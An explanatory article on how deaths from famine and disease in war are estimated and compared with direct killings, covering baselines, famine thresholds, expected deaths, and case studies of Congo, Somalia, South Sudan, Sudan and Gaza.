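# Deaths from famine and disease compared with deaths from nuclear and conventional war in estimates of catastrophic risk

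## What are direct, indirect and expected deaths?

Wars kill people directly with weapons and indirectly through hunger, disease and the collapse of medical care. Anyone who estimates catastrophic risk, the danger of events that could kill millions or billions of people, has to decide which of these deaths to count. The choice matters most for nuclear war. Blast, burns and radiation would kill people in and around the targets, while smoke from burning cities could dim the sun, ruin harvests and starve people in countries that were not bombed.

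Even for past wars, estimated death tolls can differ widely depending on which deaths are counted. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, ran a series of mortality surveys in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and estimated 5.4 million deaths above the normal level between August 1998 and April 2007. Fewer than a tenth of those people died violently, according to *The Many Victims of War* (2008), a chapter of the *Global Burden of Armed Violence* report. Most of the others died of preventable infections, malnutrition, or conditions related to pregnancy or the first weeks of life. The same report put battle deaths in the country from 2004 to 2007 at about 9,300, a figure that on its own would suggest a fairly minor conflict.

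### Direct, indirect and excess deaths

A direct death is one that the violence itself causes, through bullets, blast, burns or the radiation that a nuclear explosion gives off in its first moments. An indirect death is one that the war causes through hunger, disease, displacement or the loss of services. For example, a child may die of measles caught in a displacement camp, or a woman may die in labour because the clinic has closed.

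Researchers can often count direct deaths one by one, using information from morgues, hospitals and witnesses. Indirect deaths are harder to count, because in a poor country some children would have died of measles even without the war. So epidemiologists mostly calculate them by subtraction. They estimate deaths from all causes, using household surveys or registers, and subtract the deaths they would expect without the war, based on an assumed death rate called baseline mortality. The result is the number of excess deaths. Subtracting direct deaths from excess deaths gives the number of indirect deaths.

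Humanitarian agencies usually express death rates per 10,000 people per day. In a region of one million people, a baseline rate of 0.5 means 50 deaths a day. If war raises the rate to 1.5, there are 150 deaths a day, an excess of 100 a day or 36,500 over a year. If weapons killed 10,000 of those people, the other 26,500 are indirect deaths. But if the true baseline was 0.7, the excess falls to 29,200 and the indirect deaths to 19,200, more than a quarter lower. The direct count stays at 10,000, so an error in the baseline changes the estimate of indirect deaths by the full amount.

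Nobody can observe a baseline death rate. Checchi (2018), in *Estimation of population mortality in crisis-affected populations*, guidance for humanitarian agencies, treats it as a counterfactual, the rate that would have occurred without the crisis. Congo and Sierra Leone had registered few births and deaths for decades, and Somalia had been at war since the early 1980s, so *The Many Victims of War* doubted that Somalia's old statistics were much use for comparison. A baseline can also mislead if it is held constant. Where death rates were falling before the war, they would plausibly have kept falling, as *A method for small-area estimation of population mortality* argues, so a baseline fixed at the last year of peace understates the death toll.

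Subtracting expected deaths from total deaths gives the excess for a whole population, but it does not show which of the dead would have survived in peacetime. *A Framework for Assessing Mortality and Morbidity After Large-Scale Disasters* (2020), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, stresses this limit. Excess deaths only approximately equal direct plus indirect deaths, because a few of the people killed by bombs would have died of something else within the year.

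"Attributable" is used in two ways. Checchi gives "crisis-attributable" as another name for excess deaths, while the National Academies apply the word to single deaths. Their test for an indirect death is that it would not have happened "but for" the conditions the disaster created. They add a "partially attributable" class for deaths in which the disaster more likely than not played a part, such as a heart attack in a shelter in someone with known heart disease. A toll of "attributable deaths" may therefore be a statistical estimate, made by subtracting expected deaths from total deaths, or a count of deaths judged individually.

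Published studies often don't clearly distinguish direct from indirect deaths. *Measuring conflict related mortality in ten countries* (Mahgoub and Ferrario, 2025) reviewed 69 peer-reviewed studies covering countries from Libya to Pakistan and found that none defined direct or indirect conflict deaths. Forty-three of the studies quantified indirect deaths in some form, but only three reported them separately. Another 28 combined them with baseline deaths, so their figures included people who would have died in peacetime.

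### When hunger counts as famine

The standard definition of famine comes from the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), which governments, UN agencies and aid organisations use to grade food crises. The IPC (2024) places an area in famine when at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of young children are acutely malnourished, and at least 2 people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation or from malnutrition combined with disease. In the IPC's technical manual, the death-rate threshold for children under five is 4 per 10,000 a day. In a city of one million, the general threshold means 200 deaths a day, which would kill about 7% of the inhabitants if it lasted a year.

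A household can be in "Catastrophe", the same top grade as famine, while its district falls short of famine. Analysts can also classify a famine without a measured death rate. The IPC calls it famine "with reasonable evidence" if clear evidence shows that an area has crossed two of the three thresholds and analysts reasonably judge that it has probably crossed the third.

Violent deaths do not count towards the death-rate threshold for famine. In March 2024, the IPC Famine Review Committee (2024), the panel of independent experts who check famine findings, found that northern Gaza had already passed the thresholds for food and malnutrition. It could not reliably determine the non-trauma death rate, and it accepted the lower grade of Emergency as plausible for the time being.

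The threshold is also a fixed rate, where excess deaths are a difference from a baseline. That has odd results. Before October 2023 fewer than 0.1 people per 10,000 died each day in Gaza, so non-trauma deaths there would have to rise more than twentyfold to reach the line, as de Zwarte, de Waal and Lumey, in *Rethinking current famine classification*, a letter to *The Lancet*, point out. In rural Somalia or South Sudan a six- or sevenfold rise would do. A population with low peacetime mortality can thus suffer a great many excess deaths from hunger and never officially be in famine. (The letter also describes the IPC's August 2025 finding of famine in Gaza Governorate as retracted. That is wrong: the IPC Famine Review Committee's *Additional Considerations from the Famine Review Committee Relating to Gaza Analyses* (2025) reaffirmed that famine conditions existed there from July to mid-August.)

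A famine classification grades severity but doesn't provide a death toll. The World Peace Foundation's *How Many People Have Died of Starvation in Gaza?* sets out four possible measures: all deaths, excess deaths, excess deaths from causes other than violence, and deaths that doctors attribute to malnutrition. The last can be tiny in a food emergency even when overall mortality has doubled or tripled, because hungry people mostly die of infections and untreated illness. Excess non-violent deaths are the natural measure for comparing famine with weapons. Models of famine after a nuclear war often estimate the size of the food shortage rather than the number of deaths. They give the number of people without food, meaning those who would have nothing to eat if the available calories went to as many other people as they could sustain.

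### Three hard cases

Suppose an army surrounds a city and blocks its food, and a child inside starves. The United Nations' *SDG indicator metadata* (2024), which defines the UN's official indicator of conflict deaths, lists "intentional killing using starvation" among direct deaths, along with shooting and bombing. Epidemiologists who sort by cause of death would call the child's death indirect, because the child did not die of a violent injury. The UN's definition has moral appeal, since a commander who starves people on purpose has killed them. But a comparison of hunger with blast needs to sort deaths by what killed the person, or deaths from hunger would count as violent whenever someone intended them. The child's death is indirect under that rule, which does not imply that it was accidental or that nobody is to blame.

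If a man wounded by shrapnel dies because the hospital that could have saved him has no power, the "but for" test identifies both the wound and the lack of power as causes, so it can't show whether his death was direct or indirect. The National Academies count a death as direct when a head injury leads to a coma and then a fatal pneumonia, and count a death from lack of dialysis as indirect. *Counting Conflict Deaths* (Muggah 2015), a briefing for the UN's statistical experts, classifies deaths from longer-term injuries as indirect. The UN's definitions treat denial of care, such as stopping an ambulance at a checkpoint, as a direct cause. But Every Casualty's *Direct and indirect conflict deaths*, written for people who record war deaths, classifies a death as indirect when a seriously ill person cannot reach a hospital because of the fighting.

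There is no neutral way to decide whether a wounded man who dies because war has cut his hospital's power is a direct or an indirect death. Classifying deaths by the fatal injury is at least consistent. It makes him a direct death and a dialysis patient who dies in the same power cut an indirect one. In a nuclear war, the choice of convention could move a large number of people between the two categories, because the explosions that burned and injured them would also have wrecked the hospitals.

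A death toll needs an end date as well as a definition, because some deaths come years after an attack or war. If someone survives a nuclear bombing and dies ten years later of leukaemia caused by its radiation, the National Academies still count that as a direct death. Because people also get leukaemia without being exposed to a bomb, researchers can detect these direct deaths only as an excess over the number expected from similar people who were not exposed. A toll that ends after a few weeks will miss them. It will also miss late indirect deaths, such as those from tuberculosis that spread in a displacement camp years before. Of the 5.4 million excess deaths in the Congo estimate, 2.1 million came after the war formally ended in 2002.

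### Conditional estimates and expected deaths

The Congo figures describe a war that took place, whereas any death toll for a future nuclear war is a conditional estimate of how many people would die if a specified war happened. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) considers four such wars, which involve a single detonation, exchanges of 150 and 400 warheads, and an exchange of 2,000 warheads between major powers. A toll for the largest would not apply to the smallest or indicate how likely either is.

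Expected deaths are calculated by multiplying each possible death toll by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a nuclear war has a 2% chance of happening over some period and would kill 100 million people directly. If it happens, there is a 30% chance that it also causes a famine that kills a further 1 billion. The famine toll excludes people killed directly, because a person killed by the blast cannot also starve. This is called competing mortality, and it means that overlapping tolls cannot simply be added.

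The expected direct deaths are 2% of 100 million, or 2 million. The famine has a 0.6% chance of happening (2% times 30%), so its expected deaths are 0.6% of 1 billion, or 6 million. If it happened, the famine would kill ten times as many people as the explosions, but its expected deaths are only three times as high because it is less likely.

The 2% does not affect that comparison, because it multiplies both tolls equally. The comparison depends on the chance of famine once a war has begun. If that chance were below 10% instead of 30%, the explosions would have the larger expected toll. People who disagree about the likelihood of nuclear war can therefore still agree on how famine compares with blast, unless they also disagree about the smoke.

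Three figures accurately describe the death toll of the same hypothetical war: 1.1 billion if famine follows, 400 million on average if the war happens, and 8 million in expectation. The last figure is a probability-weighted average, and it is a poor forecast because there is a 98% chance that nobody dies.

"Expected deaths" means different things in epidemiology and risk analysis. Epidemiologists use it for the baseline number of deaths they anticipate from past data. *All-Cause and Cause-Specific Excess Mortality*, a study of the COVID-19 pandemic in north-east Iran, defines excess deaths as observed deaths minus expected deaths. In risk analysis, the term means the average death toll across possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

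Changing which deaths are counted can reverse a ranking of risks, and so can including probability. For example, the nuclear war above could be compared with a conventional war, also hypothetical, that has a 50% chance of happening over the same period and would kill 5 million people directly.

| What is counted | Conventional war | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Direct deaths if the war happens | 5 million | 100 million |
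| Expected direct deaths | 2.5 million | 2 million |
| Expected direct and indirect deaths, if the conventional war kills one person indirectly for each direct death | 5 million | 8 million |
| The same, if it kills four indirectly for each direct death | 12.5 million | 8 million |

The nuclear war would kill more people if it happened. After weighting by probability, the conventional war has slightly more expected direct deaths, but the nuclear war has more expected deaths once indirect deaths are included. The last row changes only the multiplier, the number of indirect deaths assumed for each direct one, to four, which *The Many Victims of War* gives as a reasonable average for contemporary conflicts. With that change, the conventional war again has more expected deaths.

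## How are deaths from hunger and disease counted after a real war?

Where a country registers every death, researchers can add up the deaths during a war and compare them with peacetime. Alda and Mc Evoy (2017), in *Beyond the Battlefield*, a briefing on how to measure war deaths, call this kind of continuous recording the gold standard. Countries where war causes mass hunger and disease seldom have it. Somalia, for example, last held a census in 1975. Researchers there have to estimate the death rate, the baseline and the population separately, and then combine them:

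Excess deaths = (observed death rate − baseline death rate) × population × time

If interviewers find that 2.2 of every 1,000 people died each month for 24 months in a population of 20 million, then about 1.06 million people died in all. How many of them died because of the war depends on the baseline, the death rate expected without the war.

| Baseline (deaths per 1,000 a month) | Excess deaths a month | Excess deaths over 24 months |
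|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 20,000 | 480,000 |
| 1.5 | 14,000 | 336,000 |
| 2.0 | 4,000 | 96,000 |

Raising the baseline by a third, from 1.5 to 2.0, cuts the excess by 71%. The excess is a small difference between two larger numbers, so a modest error in either one causes a large error in the excess. The population in this example is invented, but all three baselines come from a real debate about the Democratic Republic of Congo.

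### Asking households who has died

In a retrospective mortality survey, interviewers visit a sample of households and ask who lives there and who has been born or died since a certain date. People remember dates badly, so the starting date has to be one that everyone knows. In Burundi in 2000 and 2001, interviewers asked about deaths since the anniversary of the murder of Prince Rwagasore, according to *Death Rates from Malaria Epidemics, Burundi and Ethiopia*.

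The best-known surveys of this kind are the five that the International Rescue Committee (IRC) ran in Congo between 2000 and 2007. The Humanitarian Practice Network's *Mortality surveys in the Democratic Republic of Congo* recounts that when they began, the *New York Times* was reporting 100,000 deaths for the whole war, while a first IRC survey in the east had found 12,000 excess deaths in a single health zone.

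Coghlan, Ngoy and colleagues, in *Mortality in the Democratic Republic of Congo*, describe the fifth survey, which covered more of the country than any earlier one. They split the country along the 2001 military front line and drew 31 health zones at random, giving populous zones a higher chance of selection. They added four eastern zones from earlier surveys to track changes there over time. In each of the 35 zones they picked 20 villages or streets, and in each village or street they picked 20 households, for a total of 14,000 households and about 85,000 people. Nurses asked about every birth and death from January 2006 to April 2007. Families reported the causes of death, and nobody checked them.

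The survey found 2.2 deaths per 1,000 people a month. The team used the sub-Saharan African average of 1.4 as a baseline. In a population of about 60 million, the difference came to 727,000 excess deaths in 16 months, with a plausible range from 522,000 to 1.05 million. Children under five made up 19% of the people in the sample and 47% of the dead. Malaria and other fevers, diarrhoea, chest infections, tuberculosis and problems in the first weeks of life caused more than half of all deaths. Of the 2,899 deaths that families reported, only 14 were violent, or 0.4% after weighting.

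The total of 5.4 million excess deaths in the Democratic Republic of Congo combines estimates of very different quality. The International Rescue Committee had already estimated 3.3 million deaths in the eastern provinces during the war. Coghlan and colleagues added 2.1 million for January 2003 to April 2007. About 735,000 of those are for a 20-month period that no survey covered, which the team filled in by averaging the death rates measured before and after it.

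### The dispute over Congo

The Human Security Report Project, a research group at Simon Fraser University in Canada, rejected the estimate of 5.4 million deaths on two grounds, which African Arguments' *Human Security Report* (2010) sets out. One was that the surveys of 2000 and 2001 did not use representative samples. They showed death rates for young children rising steeply, which contradicted the much lower and slowly falling rates in the Demographic and Health Surveys, a standard international programme of household interviews.

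The critics also objected to the baseline. Congo was near the bottom of the region on almost every measure of development, so its death rate would have been above the African average even without a war. They wanted a baseline of about 2.0 deaths per 1,000 people a month. When they reran the last three surveys with a higher baseline, the toll fell from more than 2.8 million to under 900,000. In a population of 60 million, raising the baseline by 0.5 removes 30,000 deaths a month from the toll, or 1.8 million over five years, which is about the size of that drop.

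They also considered what would happen if Congo's death rate kept drifting down after the last survey, to an average of 2.0 over the next ten years. The IRC's method would count another 5.8 million excess deaths in that decade, while a baseline of 2.0 would give none. A baseline borrowed from better-off countries can therefore keep adding "war deaths" long after a war has ended.

Defenders of the surveys pointed out that medical journals had published them after peer review, as HuffPost's *Data Bombshell Crushes Congolese Death Reports* did. That is weak support, because reviewers had no better baseline than anyone else. The Congo Research Group (2010) had a more useful reply. The IRC had considered two lower baselines for Congo, 1.3 deaths per 1,000 people per month from the 1984 census and 1.2 from UNICEF for 1996, and chose 1.5 for its earlier surveys to avoid exaggerating the war's death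 toll. The critics' baseline of 2.0 was the death rate in western Congo in 2000, two years into the war, when Kinshasa was suffering unrest and extreme inflation, so it probably included some deaths caused by the war. The IRC's 2004 survey also measured only 1.8 in the west (though its margin of error just reached 2.0), which would be odd if 2.0 were the normal peacetime rate.

Neither side had a good pre-war measurement, but death rates can be compared between parts of Congo. In 2006–07 the five insecure eastern provinces had 2.6 deaths per 1,000 people per month, against 2.0 in the rest of the country. About 20 million people lived in those provinces, so the difference amounts to about 190,000 deaths in 16 months. Coghlan and colleagues used the African average as the baseline and estimated about 360,000 excess deaths in those provinces and as many again in the rest of the country, or about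 720,000 in total. The lower estimate leaves out anyone the war killed outside the five provinces, so the true toll probably lies between the two.

The early surveys are harder to defend, and they account for roughly 2.6 million of the 5.4 million estimated deaths. Coghlan and colleagues set out to measure deaths above the sub-Saharan baseline, and their total is a reasonable estimate of those deaths. It is probably too high as an estimate of deaths caused by the war, perhaps by millions.

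Hunger and disease killed far more people in Congo than weapons did, whichever baseline is right. Violence caused 0.4% of all deaths in 2006–07, or about 1% of excess deaths under the IRC's baseline and about 4% under the critics'. In the early surveys in the east, violence caused closer to a tenth of deaths.

### Predicting deaths where nobody could ask

Most wars are never covered by a national survey, but aid agencies run hundreds of small ones, mainly to measure malnutrition. These typically cover 300 to 1,000 households and ask about the previous three to six months. Francesco Checchi, an epidemiologist at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, and his co-workers developed a way to fill the gaps between these surveys, described in *A method for small-area estimation of population mortality*.

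The researchers first collect the small surveys and check their quality. Then they reconstruct each district's monthly population from old censuses, growth rates and records of displacement. They also gather data that exist for nearly every district and month on factors that plausibly affect the death rate, such as food prices, armed clashes, epidemics and the share of people who have fled their homes. They use the surveyed places to fit a statistical model of how these factors relate to deaths, then use it to predict death rates everywhere else. Finally, they run the model again with the values these factors would have had without the crisis. The difference between the two runs is the estimated excess mortality.

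Checchi and Robinson (2013), in *Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia*, used an early version of this method on the famine of 2010 to 2012. They drew on 205 surveys and measured access to food mainly by how many calories of staple cereal a labourer could buy with a day's wage. They estimated 258,000 excess deaths between October 2010 and April 2012, 52% among children under five. In Lower Shabelle, the worst-hit region, the crisis killed about 9% of the population and more than a sixth of the young children. At the peak, about 2.5 people per 10,000 died each day across the south and centre, more than three times the rate in Congo in 2006–07. Excess deaths began to build up in October 2010, nine months before the UN declared a famine.

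Checchi and Robinson's baseline assumed that the war continued, but that food stayed as affordable as before and hunger set off no epidemics. FSNAU, the UN's food security unit for Somalia, put the baseline at 290,000 deaths over the same period, including deaths from the conflict, which is twice the average African rate. The 258,000 deaths are therefore those caused by the food crisis, which was itself partly caused by drought, and they exclude the usual deaths from Somalia's long war. If Checchi and Robinson had used the regional average as their baseline, as the IRC did in Congo, they would have counted roughly 145,000 more deaths. Two other baselines that they tried, but trusted less, gave lower totals, the lowest being 143,000. Their margin of error for the 258,000, from 244,000 to 273,000, is much narrower because it doesn't include uncertainty about the baseline method.

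The South Sudan study, by contrast, treats the civil war as the crisis. Checchi, Testa and colleagues (2018), in *Estimates of crisis-attributable mortality in South Sudan, December 2013-April 2018*, estimated 1,177,600 deaths from all causes, of which 794,600 would have happened anyway. The difference is about 383,000 excess deaths in a population of about 10 million. They separately estimated that about 190,000 people died by violence, which leaves about 193,000 indirect deaths, or slightly more, since some of the killings would have happened without the war. Violence accounted for about half of the excess deaths, a far larger share than in Congo.

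Indirect deaths are the less certain half of the estimate. Using the death rate from the 2008 census as the baseline lowered the excess to 279,300. If violent deaths stay at 190,000, indirect deaths then fall by more than half, to about 89,000. The model was also only moderately good at predicting surveys that were not used to fit it, explaining about 30% of the variation among them. Errors for single counties partly cancel in a national total only if they are not all in the same direction.

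A newer study shows that such models can miss deaths. *Drought-attributable mortality in Somalia, 2015–2024* (Ouchtar, Ali and colleagues, 2026) used 496 surveys and estimated 71,100 or 104,700 excess deaths in the drought of 2022 to 2024, depending on which calm period served as the baseline. Its model showed no excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic, although satellite images of cemeteries in Mogadishu had shown burials rising by about half in the first wave. The model's predictors were drought, admissions for malnutrition, measles and malaria, none of which COVID-19 would have changed. The household surveys showed no obvious rise either, so the choice of predictors was not the only problem.

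### Matching lists, and the war in Sudan

Another method compares lists of the dead. Suppose one group lists 600 people who died in a city and another group, working independently, lists 400, with 200 names on both lists. The second group found a third of the people on the first list. If it also found a third of all the dead, then 1,200 people died, although the two lists together name only 800. Epidemiologists call this capture-recapture, after a way of counting wild animals. The method assumes that the lists are independent. If both groups get their names from the same hospital, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. With three or more lists, researchers can model some of that dependence.

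*Deaths, injuries and detentions during civil demonstrations in Sudan* applied the method to three lists of people killed in the protests of 2018 and 2019, matching names, dates, places and wounds. The method suits killings, which people notice and record, but deaths from hunger and disease are harder to count this way. For *Adult mortality before and during the first wave of COVID-19 pandemic*, researchers in Yemen interviewed 138 imams, health workers, community leaders and others, who named 2,445 dead people. They mentioned so few children that the researchers had to limit the analysis to people aged 15 and over, and even then the margins of error were too wide to be informative. Young children made up about half of the excess deaths in the Somali famine, so a method that misses them is poorly suited to counting famine deaths.

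In Sudan, where the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces have been at war since April 2023, lists of the dead have nonetheless been the most practical tool. AbuKoura, Checchi and colleagues (2024), in *Population mortality before and during the COVID-19 epidemic in two Sudanese settings*, had already tried the approach in two communities with the help of local informants. In November 2024 a team from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine applied it to the war, matching names from two surveys and from obituaries on social media. They estimated that more than 61,000 people had died of all causes in Khartoum State in the first 14 months, about 26,000 of them by violence. Nobody has yet subtracted the deaths expected without the war from that total, which covers only one of Sudan's 18 states.

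Even direct deaths are very uncertain for Sudan as a whole. For 2025, the monitoring group ACLED recorded about 19,000, the Uppsala Conflict Data Program put the toll above 70,000, and Paola Vesco and colleagues estimated up to 100,000, as they explain in allAfrica's *Sudan's Death Toll in 2025 Could Be As High As 100,000* (2026).

Counts of deaths from hunger are mostly incomplete. The authorities in one rebel-held area around Jebel Marra, in Darfur, reported 1,852 deaths linked to acute malnutrition, according to allAfrica's *Malnutrition Deaths Reach 1,852 in Areas Controlled By Slm-Aw* (2026). That figure covers only the cases local officials knew about, with no estimate of the ones they missed. allAfrica's *Famine in Sudan Is a Product of War, Not a Natural Disaster* (2026) gives a much larger figure, 19.5 million, but this is the number of living people who face crisis levels of hunger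 or worse, not a death toll.

A fuller estimate may take years. After the earlier war in Darfur, when aid agencies ran dozens of small surveys, researchers eventually estimated 298,000 excess deaths for 2003 to 2008, 62,000 of them violent. Checchi and colleagues cite these figures for comparison.

### Which way the errors push

Several errors make death tolls too low. Surveys miss families that died out completely, because no one is left to interview. In Congo in 2007, interviewers found no adult at home in more than a fifth of the households they tried. They had no time to go back, so they went to the nearest neighbour instead. Some of the missing people were presumably at work, but others may have fled or died. Fighting also keeps interviewers away from the worst places. The IRC's 2004 survey left out areas with 23.6% of eastern Congo's population, and it found higher death rates from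 all causes in insecure zones. Tolls also usually omit refugees who died abroad.

Parents may not mention a baby who died. In the South Sudan surveys, only about a third of the reported deaths under five were of infants, compared with 73% in a 2010 household survey, and Checchi and colleagues think under-reporting is the most likely explanation. Even a small share of omitted deaths can change the estimated excess considerably. If families in the invented population of 20 million left out one death in ten, the true rate would be about 2.44 instead of 2.2, and with a baseline of 1.5 the excess would rise from 336,000 to about 453,000.

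Other errors make tolls too high. The most important is taking the baseline death rate from places that were healthier before the war, which counts deaths from poverty as war deaths. The country's own official statistics may also set the baseline too low. Gang, O'Keeffe and Roberts (2023), in *Cross-sectional survey in Central African Republic finds mortality 4-times higher*, report a death rate four times as high as the one in UN statistics. If a country's peacetime statistics understate deaths that much, subtracting them from a survey's death rate counts ordinary deaths as war deaths. People also often remember a painful event as more recent than it was, which can inflate a toll by moving older deaths into the period the survey covers. Surveys that begin in the worst-hit places also lead to exaggerated tolls if researchers apply their rates to a whole region.

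Errors in population figures can make the estimated death toll too high or too low. Communities may report too many people if rations depend on the headcount, while families who flee through remote areas may go unrecorded. In South Sudan, Checchi and colleagues varied the census projections and the displacement figures by up to 30% each, and their estimate of excess deaths ranged from 183,800 to 580,700. They judged that, on balance, the errors in their study made the estimated toll somewhat too low.

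## How many people die indirectly for each person killed in a conventional war?

For wars that nobody has surveyed or that have not happened yet, people often estimate the full death toll by multiplying direct deaths by a number of indirect deaths per direct death, then adding the two. The total then depends mostly on the multiplier. If weapons killed 100,000 people, a multiplier of 0.5 gives a total of 150,000 and a multiplier of 9 gives a million.

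### Where the standard multipliers come from

By 2002, people had been quoting a ratio of nine indirect deaths to one direct death for at least a decade. In *Armed conflict as a public health problem*, Murray, King and colleagues (2002) traced the ratio to its original citation and found no reported evidence there. The one statistical estimate they could offer instead was much lower, and it measured disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), or years of healthy life lost to death or illness. The after-effects of wars fought between 1991 and 1997 caused about as many DALYs in 1999 as that year's fighting caused directly. They thought the evidence was too thin to estimate indirect deaths worldwide. They noted that the number could even be negative over the long run, if a war topples a government whose policies were killing people.

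The figures in use today come from *The Many Victims of War*, a chapter published in 2008 by the Geneva Declaration Secretariat, the office of a diplomatic initiative against armed violence. Its table of 13 conflicts runs from Kosovo, where researchers found no excess of indirect deaths, to Sierra Leone, with nearly 16 indirect deaths for each direct one. Ten of the 13 conflicts have ratios between 3 and 9, and the chapter gives the usual range as 3 to 15.

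The ratios in that table have a mean of about 5.8 and a median of 4.8, both higher than the well-known average of four indirect deaths for each direct death. According to an endnote, that average is based on a "qualitative assessment" of the main wars then under way and is a minimum. The chapter multiplies it by about 52,000 recorded direct deaths a year and concludes that at least 200,000 people a year were dying indirectly. This is a reasonable order-of-magnitude estimate for the whole world in 2004–07, but applying the average to a single war is much riskier.

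Several of the table's ratios are also less reliable than they look. Sierra Leone's death toll is the population it would have had in 2002, after growing by 1.96% a year since 1990, minus its actual population that year. With growth of 1.4%, which the chapter treats as unrealistically low, the ratio drops from about 16 to about 3. The ratio of 9.0 for southern Sudan corresponds to "90+" per cent of deaths being indirect, but the chapter's own case study found 1,381 direct deaths among 427,337, or more than 300 indirect deaths for each direct one. For Iraq, indirect deaths make up 63% of the total, which is a ratio of 1.7, but the table gives 3.0. The 1.7 matches a single household survey that estimated 151,000 violent deaths and 259,000 indirect ones. The 3.0 is the survey's indirect deaths divided by a much lower count of killings, compiled from incident reports.

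That mismatch matters beyond Iraq because incident reports miss many killings. *Fifty years of violent war deaths from Vietnam to Bosnia*, a summary from the health-statistics institute IHME, describes a comparison with household surveys in 13 countries, which found that incident reports caught only a third of violent war deaths. Small Arms Survey (2005), a research group in Geneva, put the true number at two to four times the reported one. In *Estimating War Deaths*, Spagat, Mack and colleagues reject the factor of three because the battle-death datasets set out to count a narrower class of deaths than the surveys do.

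Undercounting killings greatly inflates the ratio of indirect to direct deaths. Suppose a survey finds 500 excess deaths and incident reports list 100 killings, leaving 400 indirect deaths and an apparent ratio of 4. If the true number of killings was 200, the ratio is 1.5, and if it was 300, the ratio is 0.67.

Jawad, Hone and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating indirect mortality impacts of armed conflict in civilian populations*, estimated how a country's civilian death rate changed in the year after fighting, rather than using a fixed ratio. They followed 193 countries from 1990 to 2017 and allowed for income, schooling, drought and other influences. Each extra battle death per 100,000 people was associated with 1.8 more civilian deaths per 100,000 (margin of error 0.6 to 3.0). Conflicts that killed fewer than 1,000 people in a year had no clear effect.

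The same paper attributes 29.4 million civilian deaths to wars over the period. Its source for battle deaths, the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, records roughly two million for those years, which would make the multiplier more than ten. This is probably so much higher than 1.8 because the larger estimate adds 81.5 deaths per 100,000 to the death rate of any country with a war, however local the war is. In a country of a billion people, that comes to 815,000 deaths a year even if all the fighting is in one border region, so the 1.8 is more believable.

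### What moves the ratio

The ratio divides the rise in deaths from hunger and disease by the rate of killing, so anything that affects either will move it.

Poverty before the war is probably the biggest influence on the number of indirect deaths. Where many children already die of malaria and diarrhoea, closing a few clinics kills many of them. Savell's *How Death Outlives War* contrasts a region of the Central African Republic, where violence caused about 13% of all deaths, with wealthier Bosnia in the 1990s, where it caused about 67% of war deaths. Wise's *The Epidemiologic Challenge to the Conduct of Just War* (2017) makes the same contrast between very poor countries such as Congo and middle-income ones such as Bosnia and Kosovo.

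Duration raises the ratio of indirect to direct deaths because hospitals, wells and farms take years to recover after the killing stops. In Darfur the ratio was 2.3 for 2003 to 2005, while the later estimate of 298,000 excess deaths for 2003 to 2008 works out at 3.8. Intensity lowers the ratio because heavy bombardment or a short, fierce campaign raises direct deaths quickly, before people have had time to die of hunger.

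The share of people at risk who die depends on access to medical care and how quickly relief arrives. *The Many Victims of War* attributes Kosovo's low figure to its fairly good health services, the quick arrival of aid for refugees and the shortness of the war. Alda and Mc Evoy add the season and the victims' age and sex as factors. A family driven from home just before the harvest, for example, loses the whole year's food.

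Wise notes that in some wars, deaths among young children kept falling, but more slowly than before. Comparing places near and far from the fighting can still reveal the war's effect. In Africa, babies born within 30 miles of armed conflict were on average 7.7% more likely to die before their first birthday than babies born further away, according to Stanford Medicine's *African armed conflict kills more children indirectly than actual fighting* (2018). From 1995 to 2015, conflict-related infant deaths were more than three times the number of direct deaths.

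### Gaza as a test

By 19 June 2024, Gaza's health ministry had reported 37,396 people killed since October 2023. In *Counting the dead in Gaza*, a letter to *The Lancet*, Khatib, McKee and Yusuf (2024) assumed four indirect deaths for each direct death and wrote that it was "not implausible" that up to 186,000 deaths or more, or 7.9% of the population, could be attributable to the war. They called the ratio conservative because ratios in recent conflicts ranged from 3 to 15. The estimate was conditional and included deaths that would occur over months and years, even after a ceasefire, but many people repeated it as the number already dead.

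There were good reasons in advance to doubt that the multiplier would apply to Gaza. Most of the wars it is based on took place in very poor countries, often over many years. Before the war, Gaza had a young population, working hospitals and very low mortality. US Census Bureau projections for peacetime imply about 6,300 non-violent deaths a year among 2.2 million people, a death rate roughly a ninth of Congo's in 2006–07. The bombardment was also exceptionally heavy, which lowers the ratio of indirect to direct deaths.

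Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) measured both violent and non-violent deaths in *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict*. Between 30 December 2024 and 5 January 2025, Palestinian interviewers visited 2,000 households in 200 randomly chosen blocks of houses, shelters and tents. They asked each household to list everyone who had lived there on 6 October 2023 before asking what had happened to each person. The 9,729 people listed included 393 who had died violently and 64 who had died of other causes. Only 58 households refused to take part. The interviewers could not enter northern Gaza, Gaza City or Rafah, so they interviewed people displaced from those places.

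After weighting the sample to match the pre-war population, the researchers estimated 75,200 violent deaths (margin of error 63,600 to 86,800) and 16,300 non-violent deaths. About 7,700 of the non-violent deaths would have happened in peacetime, which leaves 8,540 excess non-violent deaths (4,540 to 12,500), or 0.11 for each violent death. Even with the highest figure for excess non-violent deaths and the lowest for violent deaths, the ratio would be only 0.2.

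At four indirect deaths for each violent one, 75,200 violent deaths would imply about 300,000 indirect deaths, 35 times what the survey found. The survey missed households in which nobody survived and counted an estimated 12,200 missing people as alive, and hunger was probably worse in the areas that interviewers could not reach. But at most 494,000 people remained in those areas, and more than half of them would have had to die of hunger and disease for indirect deaths to reach 300,000.

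The survey found that the health ministry's count was about 35% too low. A separate capture-recapture study, which compared overlapping lists of the dead, estimated 64,260 violent deaths by the end of June 2024, also far above the ministry's figure. So Khatib and colleagues started from too few direct deaths and, at least for the first 15 months, used a multiplier that was far too high.

A group of physicians made a similar mistake in October 2024, when they wrote to the US president that 62,413 people had starved to death. They calculated the figure from official grades of food insecurity, without counting deaths. The survey's total for all excess non-violent deaths as of three months later is about a seventh of that.

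The ratio has probably risen since January 2025, as Spagat and colleagues say, because famine followed later that year and some deaths take years to appear. But for the ratio to reach four indirect deaths for each person killed by January 2025, hunger and disease would have to kill another 292,000 people, as many as would die of non-violent causes in Gaza in 47 ordinary years.

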